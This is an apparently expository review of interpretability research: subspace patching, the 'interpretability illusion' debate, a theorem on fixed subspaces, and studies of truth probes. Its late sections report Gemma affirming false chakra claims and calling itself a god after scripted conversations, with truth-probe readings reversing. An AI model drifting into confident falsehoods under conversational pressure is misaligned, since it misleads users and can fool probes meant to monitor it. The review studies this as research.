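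Huang and Hahn suspect that subspace 9 carries a more general signal than the subject's position. If so, its role could be stable across inputs even though the label "subject's position" is too narrow.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

To test NDM on larger, newer models than GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn applied it to layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B. No detailed circuits were available for these models, so the researchers wrote prompts that should trigger two different mechanisms. An example is "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed later by "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

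The researchers made two altered versions of each prompt. One replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model had nothing to recall but could still copy. The other replaced only the first mention, so the second no longer matched any earlier name, which should disrupt copying but leave recall intact. They then patched one subspace at a time, at every token position, with activations from each altered version. They excluded people whose prizes the models didn't know, which left 552 names for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

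Without a patch, Qwen gave the answer in the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the version that prevents recall raised this to 100%, as did patching the whole activation. Patching the same subspace from the version that disrupts copying did not change the rate of recalled answers. A 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. In Gemma, some subspaces also had a strong effect in one test and a negligible effect in the other. In partitions based on raw coordinates, random rotations or principal components, a subspace that mattered in one test tended to matter in the other.

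These experiments come closer than the Gini scores to testing whether changing a subspace changes only one thing, because they test the same subspace against two mechanisms. But they test only those two, and the 256-dimensional subspace, which makes up a sixth of Qwen's residual stream, could easily affect many other behaviours that the Nobel prize prompts don't involve.

Huang and Hahn claim only that the subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that one contains knowledge from training and the other knowledge from the prompt. The subspace that affects copying might hold the person's name, which the model needs in order to find the earlier sentence, or only the fact that the name occurs twice. Some subspaces could also serve both mechanisms, even in a good partition. At early layers, for example, both mechanisms might depend on the current token. At late layers, the model may already have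 resolved the conflict and hold only the result.

### How a patch can mislead

All these experiments assume that if patching a subspace changes the output, the model normally uses that subspace to produce the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false. In their example, activations have two coordinates, x and y. The x coordinate varies between inputs, but no later component responds to it. Later components respond to y, but y is always zero on ordinary inputs.

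Let the original activation be (−1, 0) and the other one (1, 0), and patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The signed lengths of the two projections are −1/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

h' = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has turned a difference in x, which the model doesn't use, into a value of y that never occurs normally. If that value pushes the output in the expected direction, the diagonal will seem to hold the information. Yet patching x alone wouldn't change the output, and neither would patching y alone, because y is zero in both activations. Patching both coordinates would produce (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues describe x as causally disconnected and y as dormant, and call the diagonal's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

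They found a real case in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The MLP there has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the MLP's output. The earlier work on the circuit had found no significant role for this MLP, but DAS found a direction among its neurons that seemed to hold the subject's position.

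The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit gap. At 100%, the gap disappears, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Where the patch was made | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident of the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that three important name mover heads do not read. They still found a misleading direction in the MLP after replacing its weights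 with random ones, so such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. The problem isn't limited to single directions either, since 100-dimensional subspaces gave a similar result.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as reflecting how networks distribute information. Inputs and earlier layers determine how activations vary, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid directions that later components don't use. A good representation may therefore have a part that is disconnected from later computation.

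They support this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the input to the output, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as the faithful direction. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5. Patching along the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is also 5.

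Wu and colleagues then apply the test for an illusion to the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). They split it into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8, which removes four fifths of the effect. The direction therefore fails the test, even though the test's inventors consider it faithful.

This result depends on whether we rescale the connected part, which has length 0.45, to the length of one that the patching formula requires. If we do, the patched values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect survives. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss of effect greater, but in this network rescaling removes the loss. Even so, the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in such a small network. Because it has only one output, the connected part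 of every direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and after rescaling the misleading diagonal passes too. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the faithful direction. They argue that real models are different because heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and a similar rotation would have to mix activations from several of them. They also acknowledge that the MLP might contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because their argument implies that every MLP between two communicating components has such a pair, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation.

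Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. Patching the MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 performs the task correctly about 91% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, and note that their own work with DAS routinely gives much higher figures, such as 85% in one language model. Requiring a high success rate would have ruled out this direction, but circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a single component that closes nearly half the gap would normally count as important. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions in a larger GPT-2 model that did change its answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

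The diagonal patch shows how the network would respond to an activation of (0, 1). If the network never produces such an activation, the response is little evidence of the diagonal's causal role on ordinary inputs.

### Does independence rule the problem out?

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this should not be a serious problem for NDM. NDM searches for subspaces that share little information, not for ones with a large patching effect. Huang and Hahn also patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and they check the subspaces by reading their matches.

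In the two-dimensional example, NDM would choose the x and y axes over the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. An activation of (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 on each diagonal, and (−1, 0) has −1/√2 on each. Either component can be calculated from the other, so the diagonals share one bit of information, while x and y share none.

The argument holds more generally for the simplest form of the illusion. Suppose a direction that is always zero on ordinary inputs has parts in several subspaces. Those parts must cancel on every input, as the two diagonal components do to make y zero. Parts that vary can cancel only if they are correlated, so if no two subspaces are correlated, each part must be constant. Swapping the contents of one subspace then leaves the direction at zero.

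NDM's subspaces are not completely independent. With a threshold of 0.04 per dimension, two 32-dimensional subspaces can have an estimated mutual information of up to 2.56 without merging. The subject's position has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Both subspaces could therefore encode it fully and still count as separate. They may share much less information than the limit allows, but the threshold doesn't guarantee this.

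How independent two subspaces appear also depends on the text used to measure them. NDM learns from varied text, in which two subspaces might share very little information. The pairs of prompts in tests 2 and 3 differ only in the order of two names, so any subspaces that encode the order will change together. At layer 8, the second-largest effect on the subject's position was 0.78, which suggests that more than one subspace carries some of this information. Patching one of them could produce an activation in which one subspace encodes the subject as first and another encodes it as second, a combination that an ordinary prompt might never produce.

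Pairwise measurements can also all be zero when three subspaces are dependent, for example when the third records whether the other two match. Patching just one of the three breaks that pattern. If a later MLP responds to the broken pattern, the patch will trigger a response that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

Tests on Qwen suggest that low mutual information between two subspaces doesn't ensure that they have separate causal roles. Many blocks of Qwen's raw coordinates already shared little information, but in the Nobel prize tests, the blocks that affected recall tended to affect copying too.

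The second defence is stronger. Everything the model adds at a token position passes through the residual stream, so information from earlier components can't bypass the patch, as it can when the patch is in an MLP. Replacing the entire activation at the subject's position at layer 8 also changes the output substantially, which is direct evidence against a pure illusion there. In Qwen, replacing the entire activation likewise changes which answer the model gives. These results show that the model uses the information at those points, but not that each subspace's share of the effect reflects the model's ordinary processing.

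Reading the matches helps most where the label is clear. For the previous-token subspace at layer 4, the interpretation from the matches and the patching effect support each other. Subspace 9 at layer 8 has no clear interpretation to compare with the effect. An alternative is the check that Makelov and colleagues used in the residual stream, which would remove the part of the subspace that the name mover heads don't read and test whether the effect remains.

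## Do a transformer's fixed weights guarantee fixed roles?

Patching tests only the prompts a researcher tries, whereas an argument from the architecture could cover every input. After training, a transformer applies the same weight matrices to every input. An attention head picks up only what lies along the directions its matrices read. If information about the previous token lay along those directions in prose but along others in code, a head that uses it would miss it in code. The model therefore seems to have to keep each kind of information along the same directions across inputs.

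Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this reasoning into a theorem, which they call Invariant Subspace Necessity.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that attention heads copy content through fixed matrices, that another fixed matrix turns the final stream vector into logits, and that the same parameters apply at every token position. Standard models such as GPT-2 and Llama fit this description.

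The theorem covers what Saurez and colleagues call communicable features. A feature here is any function f that assigns a value to each context, meaning a text and a position in it. It is communicable if at least two contexts share a value and a fixed linear readout recovers the value in every context:

φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the activation, W is the matrix of a linear reader such as the unembedding, φ is a fixed list of weights, and g converts the feature's value into a number. If W is the unembedding, the left side is a weighted sum of the logits.

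According to the theorem, every communicable feature has a subspace that contains the relevant part of the activation in every context that expresses the feature. The subspace depends on the feature and the model's parameters, but not on the context.

The proof begins by multiplying φᵀ and W to get a single fixed vector, w, so that the readout is wᵀh(c). For example, let w = (1, 1, 0), and suppose that two texts about France produce the activations (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −5). The readout is 4 for both. The activations differ by (3, −3, 7), which is orthogonal to w because 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. Contexts with the same readout can differ in any direction orthogonal to w, but they must agree along w. Since w is the same in every context, the line it spans is also the same.

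Layer normalization complicates this because it divides each activation by a different number before the next weights are applied. Saurez and colleagues show that layer normalization still maps a fixed direction to another fixed direction, and that only the strength of the feature along it varies. Two texts about France therefore may not give exactly the same readout in a real model.

### What the definition already assumes

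The definition of a communicable feature requires a single φ that works in every context, so it assumes that the readout is fixed. The theorem's fixed subspace follows from that assumption in a line or two of algebra. If φ could vary between contexts, w could vary too, and the proof would fail.

We can therefore use the theorem to draw conclusions about "previous token" or "topic" only if one linear readout recovers that feature from every kind of text. Asking whether it does is almost the same as asking whether the feature's readable role is stable. This can only be settled empirically, because the architecture's fixed matrices don't require the model to send any particular information through them.

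The proof also doesn't show that the subspace contains all the activation's information about the feature, although Saurez and colleagues say that it does. Suppose the third coordinate always equals the sum of the first two, as in (3, 1, 4). Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) leaves (1, −1, 4), and the third coordinate still gives the feature's value. The theorem identifies one subspace from which a fixed readout can recover the feature, but there may be a second copy elsewhere in the activation.

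### One reader, two kinds of information

A fixed reader can also receive different kinds of information from different writers. Suppose again that the line of multiples of (1, 1, 0) holds the previous token in prose, with "John" at (2, 2, 0) and "Mary" at (−1, −1, 0). One attention head writes these vectors, and a second head, active only in code, writes (d, d, 0) if the current bracket is nested d levels deep. The third coordinate is 0 in prose and 1 in code.

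A later component that averages the first two coordinates computes an average of 2 both after "John" in prose and inside a double bracket in code. The weights are the same in both cases, but the 2 means something different in each.

The model could still use both kinds of information correctly with two MLP neurons that replace negative results with zero. One subtracts 10 times the third coordinate from the average. The other adds 10 times the third coordinate to the average, then subtracts 10.

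| Input | Activation | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, after "John" | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Prose, after "Mary" | (−1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Code, two brackets deep | (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The first neuron responds only to "John" in prose, and the second responds only to bracket depth in code, up to a depth of ten. Both read the same line in the residual stream, along with a coordinate that indicates the type of text.

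The theorem allows this. The number on the line is a function of the context, and a fixed readout recovers it on every input, so it counts as a communicable feature with an invariant subspace. "Previous token" doesn't count, because in code the line doesn't hold the previous token. Practically any direction in GPT-2 would also qualify, since the unembedding has about 50,000 rows for 768 dimensions, and some combination of those rows will almost certainly give that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that defining a "feature" is difficult. The theorem's definition is so broad that a direction can satisfy it even if no single human label fits.

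Saurez and colleagues argue that tokens have to share directions because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Tokens can share directions efficiently by attribute, so that "cat" and "dog" both have a component along a "mammal" direction. But the argument also allows unrelated tokens to share a direction. Saurez and colleagues point out that "mammal" and "European" are rarely both important in the same context, so "cat" and "France" could share a direction with little interference. That direction would then carry two kinds of information. This is similar to Huang and Hahn's idea that mutually exclusive features can overlap.

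Trained networks show some evidence of a related effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments on recurrent networks and small language models in which small and large values along the same axis represented different kinds of things. A component that read only the direction would treat these values as different amounts of one feature.

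### What happens with a nonlinear reader

To test the theorem, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They replaced the transformer's linear output, the unembedding matrix, with a nonlinear MLP. They also trained a linear probe on the activations the MLP reads, without letting the probe's training affect the transformer.

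The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while the probe reached about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so the probe extracted some information, but most of it was in a form the probe couldn't use. In some runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in circles, a structure that earlier researchers had found in transformers trained on similar arithmetic, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

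The result suggests that training alone doesn't always produce linear representations, and that a linear output layer can determine whether they form. The contrast with an ordinary transformer is less informative than it looks, though, because a linear output layer is itself a linear readout. If a model with such a layer answers correctly, a linear readout must be able to recover the answer.

The experiment also raises doubt about whether the theorem applies in the middle of a real model. If a nonlinear output lets a model store its answer in a form that no linear probe can read, the MLPs in earlier layers, which are also nonlinear, might let it store intermediate results the same way. Attention scores also use the stream nonlinearly, because they multiply two activations together. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may not have invariant subspaces.

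For example, suppose two coordinates, a and b, are each either 1 or −1, and the feature is whether they match. They match in the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs of activations average to (0, 0), so any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average for matches and mismatches, and no linear readout can separate them. Two neurons can separate them if one computes a + b, the other computes −a − b, and both replace negative values with zero. Their outputs then add up to 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

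A higher b indicates a match when a is 1, and a lower b indicates a match when a is −1. A researcher who collected only one kind of context would find a direction that works there but points the wrong way in the other kind. Some factuality directions reverse in a similar way during a conversation.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a useful approximation in some settings but rejects it as a universal law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly suggests that fixed linear maps may bias models toward linear features, but calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false".

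### Does a token point to its own feature?

Saurez and colleagues also derive a way to find the directions. They argue that if the token "France" mainly expresses the France feature, its vector should point along the feature's direction. The phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should then produce a vector with a component in that direction, even though the phrase doesn't contain the word "France".

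They tested this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by comparing each attention head's output for a token that names a class with its average outputs for examples of that class and of other classes. In the results figure, the token was more similar to its own class than to other classes in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. The paper's text gives the range as 89.6% to 98.6%, but the range in the figure is 86.0% to 97.6%. The text also says that the token aligned better with its own class than with "any other class", but the figure uses the average similarity to the other classes, which is an easier test to pass.

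About half the heads would pass such a test by chance, so all four results are well above chance. But passing requires only a higher similarity, whereas the theory predicts that the vectors share a direction. The experiment also uses the outputs of individual heads, while the theorem is about the whole residual stream, which includes the outputs of every head and MLP in earlier layers. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a name and its descriptions have something in common, but it isn't a direct test of a fixed subspace in the stream.

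The results for GPT-2 Small are much weaker. When Saurez and colleagues used token directions to classify sentences by six emotions, the model's best head was right 17.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Yet GPT-2's own output, scored by which emotion word it assigned the highest probability, was right 49.8% of the time. Some information about emotion therefore reaches the unembedding, which is a linear reader, even though no single head's token directions reveal it. The model may combine information from several heads, or compute the answer in its MLPs. Token directions did identify languages with 88.1% accuracy, so the method's success depends heavily on the feature.

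### Untrained weights are fixed too

An untrained transformer also satisfies the theorem's architectural assumptions. Its weights are random, but they are the same for every input. If fixed weights were enough to give each kind of information its own subspace, we should see such subspaces before training begins.

Shai and colleagues found the opposite in experiments on sequences from five random processes. At the start of training, the subspaces for the five processes overlapped substantially. About 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations at that point, compared with 11 after training.

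Two ways of tracking the processes lead to different predictions about that number. A smaller example has two processes, each with two possible states. A factored representation stores two numbers, the probability that each process is in its first state. If the processes are independent, those two numbers determine the probability of every combination of states. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, for instance, the probability that both processes are in their first state is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A joint representation stores the probabilities of the four combinations directly, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities must sum to 1.

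With N processes that each need d numbers to describe, of which one is redundant, the two representations take

joint: dᴺ − 1 dimensions

factored: N(d − 1) dimensions

For five processes with d = 3, this gives 242 and 10 dimensions. The joint representation varies more in some dimensions than in others, so Shai and colleagues also calculated that it would need 135 to capture 95% of the variation, still far more than the 11 they measured. The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before any attention head or MLP.

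Counting dimensions doesn't show whether the subspaces are orthogonal, though. The lines through (1, 0) and (1, 1) together span two dimensions, just as two perpendicular lines would, but they meet at 45 degrees. Shai and colleagues therefore also calculated an overlap score, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, 0.5 for these two lines, and 1 if one subspace contains the other. When they compared only the two main directions of each process, the score fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes. The smaller remaining variations didn't separate in the same way.

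Shai and colleagues next linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on what the earlier ones had produced. The trained model still used about 10 dimensions. That many is enough because each token reveals what every process has just produced, so the model can update its estimate of each one separately even though they influence one another. The evidence that the subspaces are orthogonal is weaker here. The researchers had previously isolated each process by varying it while holding the others fixed, which isn't possible in a chain. They used regression to recover the processes instead, and point out that regression can succeed even when subspaces overlap.

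Random errors in the tokens cause a different kind of dependence. A token that may be random is informative about either all five processes or none, and the model can't determine which, so the uncertainties about the processes become linked. In the two-process example, suppose the processes are certain to be in the same state, but each state is equally likely. Each process on its own has a probability of 0.5 for each state, as it would if the two were unrelated, so a factored representation loses the link.

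Models trained on such data nevertheless began with the factored form and moved away from it only when enough tokens were random. The role of a subspace can therefore depend on how long the model has trained and how much accuracy it would lose by keeping the factors separate.

Recurrent networks, an older type of model without attention or a residual stream, showed a weaker version of the same tendency. A plain recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 to account for 95% of the variation, and one with 64 needed about 16. So the residual stream can't be the whole explanation, although recurrent networks also apply the same weights at every position.

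These are the best-controlled results on whether models learn separate subspaces, but all five processes run in every sequence. Training therefore never includes a case where one process is absent and its subspace could be reused for something else. Natural text includes many such cases. Bracket depth, for example, matters in code but hardly ever in a novel.

### A subspace found from the weights

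If weights don't guarantee roles, they might still help us find the subspaces that matter. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions that each component writes to match those that later components read. For a write matrix W and a read matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, this is just the size of the cosine between the first one's write vector and the second one's read vector. A neuron that writes along (1, 1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 0, 0) have a coefficient of 0.71.

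In untrained models, the coefficients were about the size expected for random directions. In the seven trained models that Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of pairs of attention heads were more than two standard deviations from chance, with some pairs unusually well aligned and others unusually close to orthogonal. In two Pythia models, the unusual alignment appeared within the first thousand training steps, and the unusual orthogonality developed later. The model learns the separation, as in the experiments by Shai and colleagues.

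Wang used only these coefficients to divide GPT-2 Small's heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads by their behaviour. To measure induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and calculated how much better it predicted the copy. Freezing the outputs of the whole community at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Freezing just the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed about 2%. The community derived from the weights therefore included heads that contribute to induction without being obvious induction heads.

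Wang then looked for a subspace that the whole model uses for induction. Wang added up how strongly each direction is coupled to all the attention heads' matrices, the embeddings and the unembedding, and kept the ten directions with the highest totals. From these, Wang selected the two whose coupling to position is strongest relative to their coupling to token identity, because induction depends on position. GPT-2 has a matrix of position vectors, so the procedure uses only weights. Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang estimated position vectors from activations on random tokens.

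The resulting two-dimensional subspace was then deleted at the input to every layer and before the unembedding. The table shows the percentage of the improvement on repeated text that disappeared, with the rise in the model's loss on ordinary text, in nats, in brackets. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats.

| Model | Subspace chosen from coupling | Top two principal components of activations | Random subspace |
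|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 1.3% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

Two directions chosen from coupling are important for induction in all six models. (Wang left out a seventh, GPT-Neo, because deleting random directions already removed most of its induction.) But calling them an "induction subspace" would be misleading, particularly for the Pythia models, because deleting them disrupts far more than induction. It raises the Pythia models' loss on ordinary text by eight or more nats, which brings their predictions close to uniform guessing. The damage is more selective in GPT-2 Small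 and Large, but their loss still rises by 1.3 to 1.6 nats, which is a lot. Broad damage is expected because the method starts from the directions that components throughout the model use most. Deleting such a direction shows that the model depends on it, but not that it holds one kind of information.

Wang says that the map shows potential connections, not what passes through them. There is some evidence that the connections are used. Pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small with a coefficient of at least 0.5 had a median correlation of 0.31 in size on ordinary text, against 0.03 for random pairs. But a correlation doesn't show what information passes between the neurons. In the example with prose and code, both heads write along the same line, so each neuron has the same coefficient with both of them, and the map would look the same whether the heads were sending names, bracket depths or both.

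## When does context change what a direction appears to mean?

A direction that separates true answers from false ones on isolated questions can give the opposite reading partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in Google's Gemma 3 models in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

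### The factuality direction and the margin score

The researchers used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that no conversation should affect. Context-relevant questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), concern the subject of a particular conversation. A language model drafted the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. "Yes" and "No" were therefore correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes".

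They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that token. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe for two classes, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They used 90% of the generic questions for training and kept the rest for testing. The probe's weight vector is the "factuality" direction, and a positive score means the probe classifies an answer as factual.

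The margin score measures how well the direction separates the two answers:

margin = sum over questions of (score of correct answer − score of incorrect answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question contributes 2 − (−1) = +3. If the scores are swapped, it contributes −1 − 2 = −3. Moving both scores by the same amount has no effect, so scores of −1 and −4 also give +3, although the probe would then classify both answers as non-factual. The margin therefore shows which answer scores higher, not whether the probe classifies either one correctly.

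### Opposite day

In the first test, the user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges follow. In one, the model's scripted reply is that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. Before the instruction, the direction cleanly separated correct and incorrect answers to the held-out science questions. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples, so that false answers scored higher than true ones. An ethics direction found in the same way also reversed. Both results held in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

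Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this first direction never represented factuality. It may have represented which answer was appropriate, usually the true one because developers train models to answer truthfully. They then trained a new probe on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the true answer as factual. A direction that represented appropriateness would fail on half of this data. The new direction separates true from false answers whether or not the user has asked for false ones. The remaining probing results use it unless otherwise stated.

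### Conversations that reverse the answers

The researchers next replayed two conversations, inserting the model's turns as if Gemma had written them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

The refitted direction still separated correct from incorrect answers to generic questions, but its ranking reversed on questions about the subject of each conversation. By the end of the chakras conversation, for example, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones, while the direction still ranked the answers about sound in a vacuum correctly.

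Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

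The conversations hardly affected general knowledge. Questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model, also count as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model claims to be a god, so context affects some generic questions more than others. The researchers also chose which layer to use partly by how well the probe did on generic questions inside these conversations, which would make the direction look somewhat more stable on those questions. But the pattern does not depend on that choice, because it appears about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe can detect factuality reliably, and continues through the later layers.

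The correct answers to some questions about consciousness are open to dispute. The chakras conversation is the clearer case, which is partly why the researchers included it.

A similar reversal occurred when the researchers put the user's side of the consciousness conversation to Gemma itself, with only small changes to fit its replies, so the effect does not depend on Gemma reading another model's words. The effect seems to vary with model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, though it may simply be worse at using a long context.

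### Arguments, stories and corrections

The direction can also reverse repeatedly. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores for questions about consciousness moved back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Adding a correction to the end of the chakras conversation had a smaller effect. In this one added exchange, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras moved back toward the correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

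Fiction had much less effect. After Gemma had "written" a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its activations on related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them more, but still far less than the conversations did. False statements in the context are therefore not enough on their own to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the model's turns present them as its own claims.

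Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, with the scores depending on the part the model is playing. They see no need to conclude that the model's knowledge or "beliefs" have changed.

### A change of role or a wrong label?

The reversal has two main explanations. The direction may have changed its role, representing factuality at the start of the conversation and something else later. Or it may have had one role throughout that "factuality" describes badly. If that role is closer to "true within this conversation", only the chakra answers' value along the direction changed, just as the value in a previous-token subspace changes from "John" to "Mary".

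The direction still separated true from false answers to generic questions, which is good evidence against a change in its role across all subjects. Its role could have changed more narrowly, so that it represents factuality for most subjects and something else for the subject under discussion.

If the label "true within this conversation" is right, scores should reverse only where claims in the conversation contradict the facts. They should also follow each side of an argument, move back after a correction, and change little after an obvious fiction. The results fit all four predictions. The label also fits the results for opposite day, when the user asks for false answers but nobody presents them as true.

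The label "true within this conversation" came after the results and is loose enough to fit many of them. In a stronger test, the model would make true claims about half the questions on a subject and false claims about the other half, all in one conversation. The direction should reverse only for the second half if it represents what is true within the conversation, but for both halves if its role has changed for the whole subject.

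The model might still separate true answers about chakras from false ones, but along another direction. Lampinen and colleagues would not have found this direction because they trained their probes on generic questions. One could check for it by training and testing a new probe on chakra questions at the end of the conversation.

Saurez and colleagues' theorem does not help us choose, because "true within this conversation" could have a fixed subspace even if factuality does not have one.

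### What other truth probes suggest

Some earlier work supports making a direction's label depend on context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether a statement's score along a truth direction depends on the text before it. In a typical example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" comes before the hypothesis "The children are wet".

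In one experiment with school science questions, researchers trained a probe on Llama 2 7B using inputs without premises. The average probability it gave to a hypothesis was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises, and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The probe's direction therefore responded to claims in the context even though its training inputs had none.

Moving a premise's activations toward "false" along the direction lowered the scores of hypotheses the premise supported and raised the scores of those it contradicted, by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses a premise's position along the direction when computing whether related statements are true.

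The direction also seems to contain some information about the context that is unrelated to truth, so "true given the context" isn't quite right either. Replacing the premises with random characters shifted the same probe's score by about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises had nearly as large an effect. Probes trained with premises present did better, but irrelevant text still changed their scores by more than half as much as relevant text did.

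A model may learn a context-dependent direction because keeping track of how reliable the text has been helps it predict what comes next. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes this explanation and tests some of its predictions in Llama 3 8B. False sentences earlier in the text affected the model's predictions, and intervening in the truth subspace tended to make the correct answer more likely even after misleading sentences.

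Role-play alone does not always reverse a truth probe's output. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters. When the prompt described Charles Darwin, for example, they tested false statements that Darwin would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The model took on the characters' identities in every test, but the probe's scores for falsehoods the characters would have believed shifted only slightly relative to other falsehoods and did not cross to the true side.

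Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). If that holds generally, "what this character would say" is the wrong label for the truth direction.

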